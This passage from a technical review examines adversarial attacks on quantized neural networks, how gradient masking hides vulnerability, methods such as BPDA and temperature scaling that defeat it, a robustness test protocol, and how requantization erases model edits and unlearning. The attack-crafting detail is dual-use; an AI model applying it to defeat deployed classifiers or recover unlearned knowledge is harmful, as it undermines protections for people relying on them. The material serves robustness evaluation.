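The equivalence probably doesn't carry over to a short attack on an input. Schoenbauer and colleagues didn't test attacks, so this is an inference from how the gradient is computed. The attacker needs surrogate derivatives only when the activations are quantized, and these derivatives then apply inside the network, on many paths from a pixel to the loss. Suppose there are two paths, each with a surrogate derivative of 1, and they contribute 1 and −0.8 to the pixel's gradient, for a total of 0.2. If a different surrogate has a derivative of 0.5 on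 the first path and 1 on the second, the total is −0.3, and the attacker changes the pixel in the opposite direction. For a latent weight, by contrast, a positive surrogate derivative multiplies the whole gradient and can't change its sign. Errors also have little time to average out in an attack of 20 large steps.

### Why a single edit doesn't share these benefits

A single edit or bit flip uses the same gradient as training but has no latent weight to accumulate later gradients. None of these papers compares the two cases directly, but their mechanisms suggest that a single edit loses most of the benefit. If a noisy batch gives the wrong sign, the code moves the wrong way and no later batch corrects it. If the code overshoots, the gradient at the new value may point back, but no later update applies it. Flipping a high bit also moves the weight many steps at once, whereas training would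 usually recompute the gradient many times along the way.

An editor who recomputes the gradient after every change regains some of this protection. Creating new latent weights from the stored codes also helps, but it doesn't restore the original ones. Every new latent weight starts at the centre of its cell, so weights that share a scale and receive equal updates cross into the next cell at the same time. In the example with loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1.2)², two latent weights that both start at 1 cross together, which raises the loss. If they had started at 1 and 0.9, the second would have crossed first, and the loss would have fallen.

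## Attacks on inputs: real robustness and failed gradients

Someone attacking an input has no latent weights either, and usually takes only a few dozen steps. If the attack fails on a quantized network, the network may be robust, meaning that no harmful perturbation exists within the permitted range. Or such perturbations may exist but the gradient didn't lead the attacker to them, which researchers call gradient masking.

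The usual measure of success is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. This accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might lower it.

### Signs of masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces gradient masking to three kinds of gradient. Shattered gradients come from numerical errors or from operations that have no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or its inputs. The third kind is vanishing or exploding gradients, which often occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Rounding activations shatters gradients, and a quantized network can also have vanishing gradients.

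A white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who can only query the network or reuse perturbations made for another network. If the black-box attack works better, the gradient is probably masked. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also describes a mixed case, where high accuracy under white-box attack and fair accuracy under black-box attack suggest some masking and some real robustness.

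Other checks vary the attack itself. More steps should help until the attack converges, and a large enough perturbation should fool any network. If repeating the attack from new random starting points helps a lot, each single run was probably getting stuck. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, more steps also don't help an attack that has already found the worst perturbation. A network that passes every check may still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried.

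### The straight-through estimator as a way around masking

Athalye and colleagues attack shattered gradients with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose an operation *g*, such as reducing the number of colours in an image, comes before a classifier *f*. The attacker runs *g* unchanged in the forward pass, and in the backward pass replaces it with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, the identity is good enough:

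$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(g(x))\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, \ell\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

This is the straight-through estimator, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as a simple special case of BPDA. BPDA also covers replacements inside the network, such as the surrogate derivatives for quantized activations.

For example, let *g* round pixel values to multiples of 32, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 in steps of 2. A pixel of 106 rounds to 96. If the gradient at 96 indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker moves the pixel to 108, 110, 112 and then 114. At 114 it rounds to 128, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 32. But a pixel of 100 can rise only to 108, which still rounds to 96. No attack within the limit can change its rounded value, so that part of the robustness is real.

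The forward pass has to keep the true operation. According to the review, an attack that uses the approximation in both the forward and backward passes can become significantly less effective, because it computes the loss of a different network. Athalye and colleagues concede that the replaced gradient is imperfect, but find it good enough over many steps.

BPDA can also reveal gradient masking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that if a network's own gradient is informative, an approximate one shouldn't work better. The full gradient always did better in its test, which covered only two images. This comparison doesn't work for quantized activations, because their exact gradient is zero and any surrogate would do better. The attacker has to instead compare several surrogates with each other and with attacks that use no gradient.

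### Masking without any rounding in the way

A straight-through estimator can't repair every masked gradient. The clearest case is Gupta and Ajanthan's study of binary networks, first released in 2020. Earlier work had credited binary weights with real robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan used PGD to attack classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, taking 20 steps and changing each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. The last column shows results for a repaired version of the attack, also run from one random start.

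| Network | Quantized part | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Repaired PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | none | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
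| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The binary networks showed signs of gradient masking even before the repair. More steps didn't make the attacks more successful, and perturbations made for a full-precision network fooled the binary networks more often than direct attacks did. Only the test with larger perturbations looked normal, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to the random starting point.

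In the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the attack failed repeatedly on the same images. About 29% of the correctly classified images survived one run, and 17.91% of the test set survived 20 runs. If each run had an independent 29% chance of failing on any image, almost none would have survived all 20.

With binary weights alone, the gradient for the image is exact, so the bias of the straight-through estimator can't explain the failure. The cause lies at the end of the network. There, the softmax function turns the logits *a*ⱼ, one for each class, into probabilities *p*ⱼ. For the usual cross-entropy loss and correct class *k*, the chain rule gives

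$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla_x a_j = \sum_{j\neq k} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x a_j - \nabla_x a_k\big)$$

where *y*ⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gupta and Ajanthan call the differences *p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ the error signal. The gradients of the logits form the Jacobian, a matrix that says how every logit responds to every pixel. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, every wrong class has a tiny *p*ⱼ and the gradient nearly vanishes.

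In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would still have a usable sign. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds *p*ₖ to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads the others by more than about 17, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit disappears. At leads of roughly 90 to 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also become zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so a larger step size doesn't help.

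Measurements on 500 correctly classified images support this explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the vector of gradient signs has a length of √3072 ≈ 55.4 if no entry is zero. The average length was about this maximum for the full-precision ResNet-18 but only 43.9 with binary weights, so between 21% and 37% of the binary-weight network's entries were exactly zero.

Binary weights made this worse because they gave the network a larger Jacobian. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches changes in the image, averaged 35.3 with binary weights and 8.1 at full precision. A network that stretches its inputs more tends to produce larger logits, which saturate the softmax. A uniformly larger Jacobian wouldn't change any sign by itself.

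### Repairing the gradient with a temperature

The repair multiplies all logits by a positive number β before the softmax, a technique known as temperature scaling. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x \ell(\beta) = \beta \sum_{j\neq k} p_j(\beta)\,\big(\nabla_x a_j - \nabla_x a_k\big)$$

The probabilities *p*ⱼ(β) vanish if β is too large, and the factor in front of them vanishes if β is too close to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose a value in between.

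Network Jacobian scaling sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of the Jacobian, estimated from 100 test images. In the example with binary weights, that is 1/35.3 ≈ 0.028, which shrinks a lead of 50 to 1.4. The method also makes sure that the probability of the correct class stays at least ρ below 1. Let γ be the gap between the largest and smallest of *d* logits. Each wrong class then has at least e^(−βγ) times the probability of the correct class, so

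$$p_k \le \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}}$$

Requiring the right side to be less than 1 − ρ and solving for β gives the limit

$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

With ten classes and their choice of ρ = 0.01, the limit is 6.79/γ, or about 0.136 for a gap of 50.

Hessian norm scaling needs no such setting. For each image, it tries 100 values of β and keeps the one for which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this response. In a network made of straight-line pieces, such as one with ReLU activations, the Hessian is

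$$\beta^2\, J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, J$$

where *J* is the Jacobian. With only two classes, its size is proportional to β²*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ). Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives βγ ≈ 2.4, so the method rescales the logits until the network is about 92% confident, however confident it was before.

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so in exact arithmetic the temperature β changes only the length of the gradient, not its signs. It can therefore help a sign attack only by undoing numerical losses. With more classes, β also shifts weight among the wrong answers. A small β spreads the attack over all classes, and increasing it concentrates the attack on the runner-up.

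With either choice of β, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights to 0.00%. On the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark, with half the permitted change, accuracy fell to between 0 and 2.73%. Hessian scaling also strengthened the single-step attack FGSM, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 40.49% to 2.51%. Scaling adds little time, as making one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds originally, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

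The saturated softmax was probably the main cause of the failed gradients. When Gupta and Ajanthan kept the ordinary attack but used a loss based on differences between logits, accuracy on the ResNet-18 with binary weights fell from 26.98% to zero without any temperature scaling. For the version with binary activations, the limit on confidence made Jacobian scaling move the average singular value away from its target, from 1.11 to 0.22, but the attack still worked almost perfectly.

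Quantized activations, however, remain the harder case. With them, the scaled attack reduced accuracy to 0.03%, compared with 4.57% for the logit-based loss and 21.45% for Square Attack, which uses no gradient. Few of the gradient signs were zero before scaling, so the temperature must have helped by restoring lost terms or changing the balance between classes.

The repaired attack also distinguishes robust networks from those that only seem robust because their gradients are masked. Gupta and Ajanthan trained some networks on adversarial examples, the standard way to make them robust. One of these, a ResNet-18 with binary weights, kept 41.34% accuracy under ordinary PGD and about 40.7% under the repaired versions. It therefore kept most of its robustness under the repaired attack, which had eliminated the apparent robustness of ordinary binary networks.

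Binary weights don't always cause gradient masking either. Binary networks for ImageNet usually have full-precision first and last layers and scale factors in each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in such networks, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

### When activations are quantized too

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of quantization directly. They trained networks with 1 to 4 bits, quantizing either the weights alone or the activations as well. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that fools the network. SPSA and ZOO estimate gradients from the network's outputs alone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack was:

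| Quantized part | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| weights, 1 bit | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| weights and activations, 1 bit | 66% | 11% | 16% | 56% |
| weights and activations, 2 bits | 6% | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| weights and activations, 4 bits | 6% | 5% | 0% | 73% |

Bernhard and colleagues found that quantizing the weights made no difference, even at 1 bit. Their result may differ from Gupta and Ajanthan's because they kept the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan's CIFAR-10 networks were binary throughout. This explanation fits the ImageNet result and suggests that the precision of the first and last layers matters more than the number of bits in the layers between them.

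The fully binary network shows clear gradient masking. With the same limit per pixel, BIM left 66% accuracy and SPSA left 16%. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the quantized activations. But the Carlini–Wagner attack also relies on the straight-through estimator, and it left only 11%. It uses logits, while BIM's loss passes through a softmax, so saturation may explain part of BIM's failure here too. The comparison isn't exact, because the Carlini–Wagner attack may change single pixels by more.

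ZOO fails for a different reason. It estimates the gradient by changing one pixel slightly in both directions and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the two pixel values. The estimate is zero if no activation crosses a rounding boundary, and can be enormous if one does. At 2 bits, the network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO but only 6% under BIM with the straight-through gradient. Testing with ZOO alone would have made a very fragile network look robust.

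When ZOO succeeded, it often found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack. At 2 bits, their average Euclidean length was 0.13 for ZOO and 0.60 for Carlini–Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that ZOO estimates the true gradient better at these points. The smaller perturbations are weak evidence for this, because the averages cover only successful attacks. The 2-bit network was right on 87% of the test set without an attack, so ZOO fooled it on few additional images, probably those closest to a decision boundary. At 4 bits, ZOO's perturbations were larger, averaging 1.09 against 0.60 for Carlini–Wagner.

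The function that comes before the rounding also matters. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, repeated an earlier defence that passes activations through tanh before quantizing them to 2 bits. They trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and attacked it with PGD, both directly and with perturbations made for a separate VGG-16:

| Activations | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
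|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

With tanh, the direct attack did worse than the transferred one, which is the classic sign of masking. ReLU6, which cuts values off below 0 and above 6, showed no sign of masking and no gain in robustness. The straight-through estimator removes the rounding from the backward pass but keeps the slope of tanh, so gradients can still be uninformative, although Lin and colleagues had expected the estimator to solve this problem. At an input of 2, the slope is 0.07, and three such layers shrink a gradient about 2,800-fold. The gradient then mostly reflects the few paths with smaller activations, even if a slightly larger change in the image would also affect the other paths.

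Full-precision networks can also have masked gradients. When Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on FGSM examples, it kept 94.18% accuracy under a direct FGSM attack but only 51.65% under a transferred one.

Rounding can also make a network more fragile for reasons unrelated to masking. Lin and colleagues measured how far an attack moved the first layer's activations. With 3-bit rounding, small perturbations shrank, but those above about 3 out of 255 grew, just as the pixel with value 106 jumped by 32 in the earlier example. Later layers enlarged these further. Under FGSM, accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at 5 bits and 8.5% at 2 bits.

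The defence limits how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation. With it, a 1-bit network kept 53% accuracy under FGSM, but only 4% under PGD with the same limit on perturbation size. Against PGD, the defence helped mainly when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy from 43% to 50%. The undefended full-precision network kept only 1% under PGD, so the large differences under FGSM are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

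### Eight bits: almost the same gradient

At 8 bits, the rounding steps are much smaller, and in the best recent test the straight-through gradient hardly differs from the full-precision one. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, studied networks that guess from brain signals (EEG) which of four movements a person is imagining. They quantized the weights and activations of two small networks and tested them on nine people. For EEGNet, PGD used 20 steps and five restarts:

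| Version of EEGNet | No attack | PGD | Attack made on full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | – |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| 8 bits, quantization-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% | 22.70% |

To compare transferred and direct attacks, Rehman and Shafique divide the accuracy lost to one by the accuracy lost to the other:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

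For the network rounded after training, this ratio is (57.42 − 22.78)/(57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. In the other direction, from the 8-bit network to the full-precision one, it is 0.997.

The reason is that the input gradients at 8 bits and full precision pointed in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.998, and 98.6% of their signs agreed. Removing half of the weights changed the gradient more, giving a similarity of 0.921, but barely affected accuracy under direct attack.

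This is good evidence that 8-bit rounding adds no masking in these networks. It can't exclude masking that the quantized and full-precision versions share, since an attack would fail in the same way on two networks with nearly identical gradients. However, the attack evidently works, because PGD pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, and in a pilot test 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same result. The study covers only two small networks and one kind of signal, and it includes no gradient-free attack.

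These results also affect how we interpret older findings on transfer. Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between precisions and that the gradients were nearly perpendicular. But they trained each network separately, which can produce different gradients even without quantization, and they didn't compare two separately trained full-precision networks. Rehman and Shafique derived their 8-bit networks from the full-precision ones, which isolates the effect of rounding much better.

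### Two and four bits: robust pixels, vulnerable patches

With fewer bits, the evidence is harder to interpret. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, report that 2-bit and 4-bit image classifiers resist small pixel changes better than full-precision ones, but lose accuracy faster as the permitted change grows. In one comparison, they attacked networks with 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

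| Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.28% | 3.21% |
| Rounded after training | 71.77% | 8.32% |
| Quantization-aware training | 74.92% | 52.64% |

An ordinary network that keeps 52.64% accuracy under attack without adversarial training should arouse suspicion. Guesmi and colleagues say that quantization-aware training adapts the network to quantized gradients, while rounding after training distorts them. But distorted gradients should hinder the attacker, and the network rounded after training was easier to fool. Gradient masking in the quantization-aware network would explain the gap at least as well. They could have tested this by transferring the perturbations that defeated the full-precision network, or by using a logit-based loss, but they report neither test for this comparison.

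For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, they also used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack and a logit-based version of PGD. This makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments, a fully binary ResNet-18 kept some accuracy under both kinds of attack, but temperature scaling reduced that accuracy almost to zero.

The results on patches are more convincing. A patch is a small, conspicuous pattern that an attacker pastes onto an image. Guesmi and colleagues made patches using full-precision networks and tested them on quantized ones, so the attack needed no gradients from the quantized networks. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 86.43% of CIFAR-10 images, the 8-bit version on 83.24% and the 2-bit version on 73.08%. On ImageNet, the success rate against ResNet-34 fell from 98.08% at full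 precision to 52.25% at 2 bits.

Each successful attack proves that the quantized network is vulnerable. Although success rates are lower at 2 bits, the 2-bit network may not be more robust, because a patch made for it might succeed more often.

A companion paper, *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024), tries to explain why patches work so much better than pixel attacks by comparing the gradients of quantized networks with those at full precision. For patches, the cosine similarity was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits, while for pixel attacks it dropped to 0.08 at 2 bits. The 8-bit value is far below the 0.998 of the EEG networks, so rounding alone is unlikely to have caused it, and training may have moved the networks apart. The difference between 0.10 and 0.08 is also too small to explain the patches' advantage.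 A simpler reason is that a patch can change its pixels by any amount, so its effect easily crosses rounding boundaries.

These experiments don't support a general rule about transfer. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized networks than against dense ones, but they succeeded less in the experiments of Guesmi and colleagues, and there was almost no difference at 8 bits in the EEG study. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* also attributes masking to heavy quantization in general, but the reason it gives, the zero derivative of rounding, applies only to quantized activations.

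### From simulated rounding to integer hardware

Nearly all of these attacks run on a floating-point simulation of the quantized network, but the deployed network may use integer arithmetic. The two can differ in how they round ties, in the order in which they round and rescale, and in which layers they quantize. Deployment software often merges neighbouring layers, and falls back to floating point where the hardware has no suitable integer operation.

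Rehman and Shafique tested this with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, on a small Jetson Orin Nano computer. They took one of their three training runs for each person and replayed the inputs on the device:

| | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction, ordinary inputs | 97.42% | 94.91% |
| Same prediction, attacked inputs | 97.84% | 94.98% |
| Change in accuracy on the device, ordinary inputs | −0.23 points | −0.93 points |
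| Change in accuracy on the device, attacked inputs | +0.19 points | +0.54 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, although 2% to 5% of individual predictions did. A simulation can therefore estimate how vulnerable a network is, but it can't guarantee that a particular attack will work on the device. TensorRT quantized the network only partly, using 8-bit integers where it could and 32-bit floating point elsewhere, including in one of EEGNet's convolutions. The conversions between formats probably explain why EEGNet took about twice as long to run after quantization.

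*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports closer agreement between simulated networks and versions that multiply 8-bit integers in ONNX Runtime. Across 210 trained networks, only 240 of 964,920 predicted labels changed, an agreement of 99.9751%. The test used ordinary inputs, and adversarial inputs are likely to be more sensitive to the difference.

Whether conversion can change a prediction depends on the margin, the winning logit's lead over the runner-up. If conversion changes each logit by at most δ, it changes the difference between two logits by at most 2δ, so the label can change only if the margin is at most 2δ. All 240 changed predictions met this condition. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves a margin close to zero, so a tiny numerical difference can flip the label back. The Carlini–Wagner attack can continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount, κ. Setting κ above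 2δ ensures that the attack still works after conversion.

An attacker who targets the device directly sees only confidence scores or labels, so uninformative feedback is a problem again. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Costa and colleagues found 8-bit networks on such hardware more robust to some attacks than full-precision ones. The study applied existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware. If a device reports confidence in steps of 1/256, for example, a small change in the image often leaves the score unchanged, and comparing scores then gives the attacker no information. The attacker could still simulate the device, use the simulation's gradients to craft an attack, and transfer that attack to the device.

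### A test protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for testing a quantized classifier:

1. List which weights, activations and layers the deployed network quantizes. If it rounds only weights, use the ordinary gradient. If it rounds activations, keep the true rounding in the forward pass and try at least two surrogates in the backward pass, including the clipped straight-through estimator.
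2. Before attacking, count the gradient entries that are exactly zero and check how confident the network is. Run the attack with the usual loss, with a logit-based loss and with rescaled logits, even if no entry is zero.
3. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Then increase the permitted perturbation until the network fails. If it never does, the attack is broken.
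4. Transfer perturbations from the full-precision parent and from a separately trained network, and add a gradient-free attack that tolerates steps in the loss, such as SPSA.
5. Count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it. If a transferred or gradient-free attack succeeds where the direct ones failed, improve the direct attack and repeat.
6. Replay the successful inputs on the real device, after pushing them past the decision boundary by more than the measured difference in logits, and report the accuracy there as well.

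## Edits that disappear or change when the weights are rounded again

Model editing, unlike an attack on an input, changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question and otherwise behaves as before. For example, a bank might want its language model to name BP's new chief executive without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed most editing methods for full-precision weights. Using them on a model stored as 4-bit codes requires rounding the edited weights back to codes, and this requantization can erase the edit or turn it into a different one.

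### A rank-one edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a widely used editing method. ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer as a memory. The matrix takes in a key *x*, a vector that represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and outputs a value *y*, from which later layers derive facts about the subject.

ROME computes the key by averaging the layer's activations at the last word piece of the subject over 50 short random prefixes. Gradient descent then finds a value that makes the model produce the new answer, say "Paris", while a penalty keeps its general description of the subject close to the old one. Finally, a formula writes the pair into the matrix:

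$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(y - Wx)\,(C^{-1}x)^\top}{x^\top C^{-1} x}$$

Here *C*, estimated from ordinary text, measures how the components of typical keys vary together. Using it helps limit the edit's effect on other subjects. Multiplying the new matrix by *x* gives exactly *y*. The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector. In full precision, the language model GPT-2 XL produced the edited statement correctly in 99.8% of 10,000 tests.

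With weight-only quantization, the gradient that finds *y* is exact. The trouble starts when the new matrix has to fit the grid.

### Half a step or nothing

A weight that comes from a stored code *k* lies exactly on the grid, at *sk*. If an edit adds δ and the user then rounds to the nearest code at the same scale, the result is

$$k_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{sk + \delta}{s}\right) = k + \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

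unless the clamp intervenes. Any change smaller than half a step disappears, and any larger one becomes a whole number of steps. At a scale of 0.1, a change of 0.04 becomes 0, while 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1.

A small matrix shows what this does to an edit. Let the scale be 0.1 and

$$W = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 & 1 \\ 5 & 0 & -4 \\ -1 & 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

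The output is (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), and the editor wants (0.62, 0.84, 0.96). If *C* is the identity matrix, the formula gives the changes on the left, and rounding turns them into those on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.02 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.04 & 0.04 \\ 0.12 & 0.06 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Output | Intended change | Realized change |
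|---|---|---|
| first | +0.12 | 0 |
| second | +0.24 | +0.2 |
| third | +0.36 | +0.4 |

The first output doesn't change, and the third changes too much. The exact edit doesn't affect the outputs for the input (1, −2, 0), because that vector is perpendicular to the key. After rounding, the edit raises the second output for that input by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1. Rounding would have erased an edit one third as large.

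Wide layers make the threshold harder to reach, because the edit spreads over more weights. Suppose a row has 1,000 weights and the key is 1 in every position. To raise the output by 1, the formula changes each weight by 0.001, and rounding removes every change. The output stays the same until the requested increase reaches 50, when every weight rounds up by a full step of 0.1 and the output rises by 100. Real keys are uneven, so the weights that multiply the largest activations usually cross the threshold first.

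The half-step threshold applies only to weights that start on the grid. If the editor still has the full-precision weights, they lie at different positions within their cells, and a change of 0.001 moves about 1% of them across a boundary. In the row of 1,000, about ten codes rise by one step, so the quantized model's output rises by the intended 1 on average, give or take 0.3. The same edit would disappear if it were made after the first rounding.

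Rounding can undo much of the effect of unlearning, which edits a model to remove knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models unlearned at full precision retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. They attribute this to the small size of the updates, which leaves most weights with the same codes as before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

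That can't be the full explanation, because the few codes that do change can account for much of the average effect. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls the share of edited weights whose codes change the "bin-change fraction". A low fraction doesn't prove that an edit is lost, for the same reason. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes an additional cause, that unlearning often works only in a narrow region of weight space and rounding moves the weights out of it.

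### Sequential edits on a 4-bit language model

Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, tested repeated edits on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3.4 billion parameters, in 4-bit form. The edits concerned facts about British companies, such as who runs them. All five methods achieved nearly 100% success on the prompt used for the edit, but they did much worse on paraphrases of it:

| Method | Success on paraphrases |
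|---|---|
| MEMIT | 12% |
| EasyEdit | 14% |
| ROME | 15% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 22% |
| CACHE-UK | 28% |

CACHE-UK edits a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, a pair of thin matrices *B* and *A* whose product the model adds to a frozen weight matrix. It makes a rank-one change to *B*, strengthens that change for prompts with financial keywords, and weakens later edits if the model starts to fail on a fixed set of other facts. Its final score for lost knowledge was about 55%, compared with 61% to 66% for the other methods.

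Lakra and Feng attribute the difficulty to a "resolution barrier". They say rounding erases any update whose largest entry is smaller than one full step. But with nearest rounding the limit is half a step, so a change of 0.07 with a step of 0.1 becomes 0.1 rather than zero.

More importantly, the results don't fit the explanation. If rounding had erased the edits, the model would have kept giving the old answers, but it gave the new answer to nearly every edited prompt. CACHE-UK also avoids rounding its edits to 4 bits, since it makes them in a higher-precision adapter that it never merges into the 4-bit weights.

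The poor results on paraphrases must therefore have other causes, at least for CACHE-UK. One possible cause is the location of the edit, because the adapter sits in the attention layers, while ROME was designed for a different part of the network. Another is interference between successive edits. Lakra and Feng mention paraphrase scores of 70% to 90% for full-precision models in earlier work, but those come from other models and benchmarks. They ran no full-precision control, adapted the competing methods themselves, and report a single run, so the gap between 22% and 28% is only suggestive.

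*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) varied the precision and found that editing performance fell most steeply between 4 and 2 bits. Editing after compression generally worked better than editing before it, although for quantization the best order depended on the method. These results are consistent with the half-step rule, which applies only if the edited matrix is rounded again.

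An edit can survive rounding if it stays in a separate adapter. In *LadderEdit* (2026), storing the adapters for 2,000 edits in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B only from 0.94 to 0.93. A separate adapter has its own scale to fit its small entries, whereas a merged edit has to use the much coarser grid of the original weights.

### Merging an adapter and rounding again

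Keeping an adapter separate takes extra memory and slows the model down a little, so many users would rather merge it into the weights. Wu and colleagues measured how much merging hurts the performance of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a 16-bit adapter on top of the 4-bit model, then either kept it separate or merged it and rounded the result to 4 bits. They compared the two versions on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; MASSIVE, which tests whether a model correctly parses a user's command; and AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers.

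| Version | GSM8K, accuracy | MASSIVE, exact match | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, no fine-tuning | 25.85% | 0.00% | 46.16% |
| 4-bit with separate adapter | 38.21% | 63.39% | 53.89% |
| Merged and rounded to 4 bits | 24.79% | 0.00% | 33.68% |

On the first two benchmarks, the merged model returns to its performance before fine-tuning, as the half-step rule predicts. On AlpacaEval it is clearly worse than the model without fine-tuning, so requantization can also do damage beyond undoing the fine-tuning.

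*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, accuracy was 49.2% before fine-tuning, 93.0% with the adapter and 55.6% after merging and rounding.

They point out that a more careful quantizer can make this worse. Many quantizers search for the codes and scales that best reproduce the given weights. The original quantized weights are an allowed answer, and they differ from the merged weights only by the small update, so the search tends to return the original model. In gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the median change was 45 to 200 times smaller than the distance to the nearest rounding boundary. On Banking77, searching for the best scales lowered this model's score by 17.3 points, while plain rounding lowered it by only 0.8.

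Plain rounding did well here because the scales changed. In this model's format, every scale is a power of two, and the quantizer recomputes it for each block of 32 weights. A tiny increase in a block's largest weight can double the scale. Some of the old weights then lie exactly halfway between two values on the new grid, so even a very small update decides which way they round. This is probably why the fine-tuning survives in such blocks.

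Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether these blocks are responsible. The scale changed in 30.2% of blocks. Merging only those blocks gave an accuracy of 89.6%, about the same as merging all blocks (89.4%), while merging only the others gave 74.7%, about the same as no fine-tuning (74.6%). The half-step rule therefore holds only if the scales stay the same.

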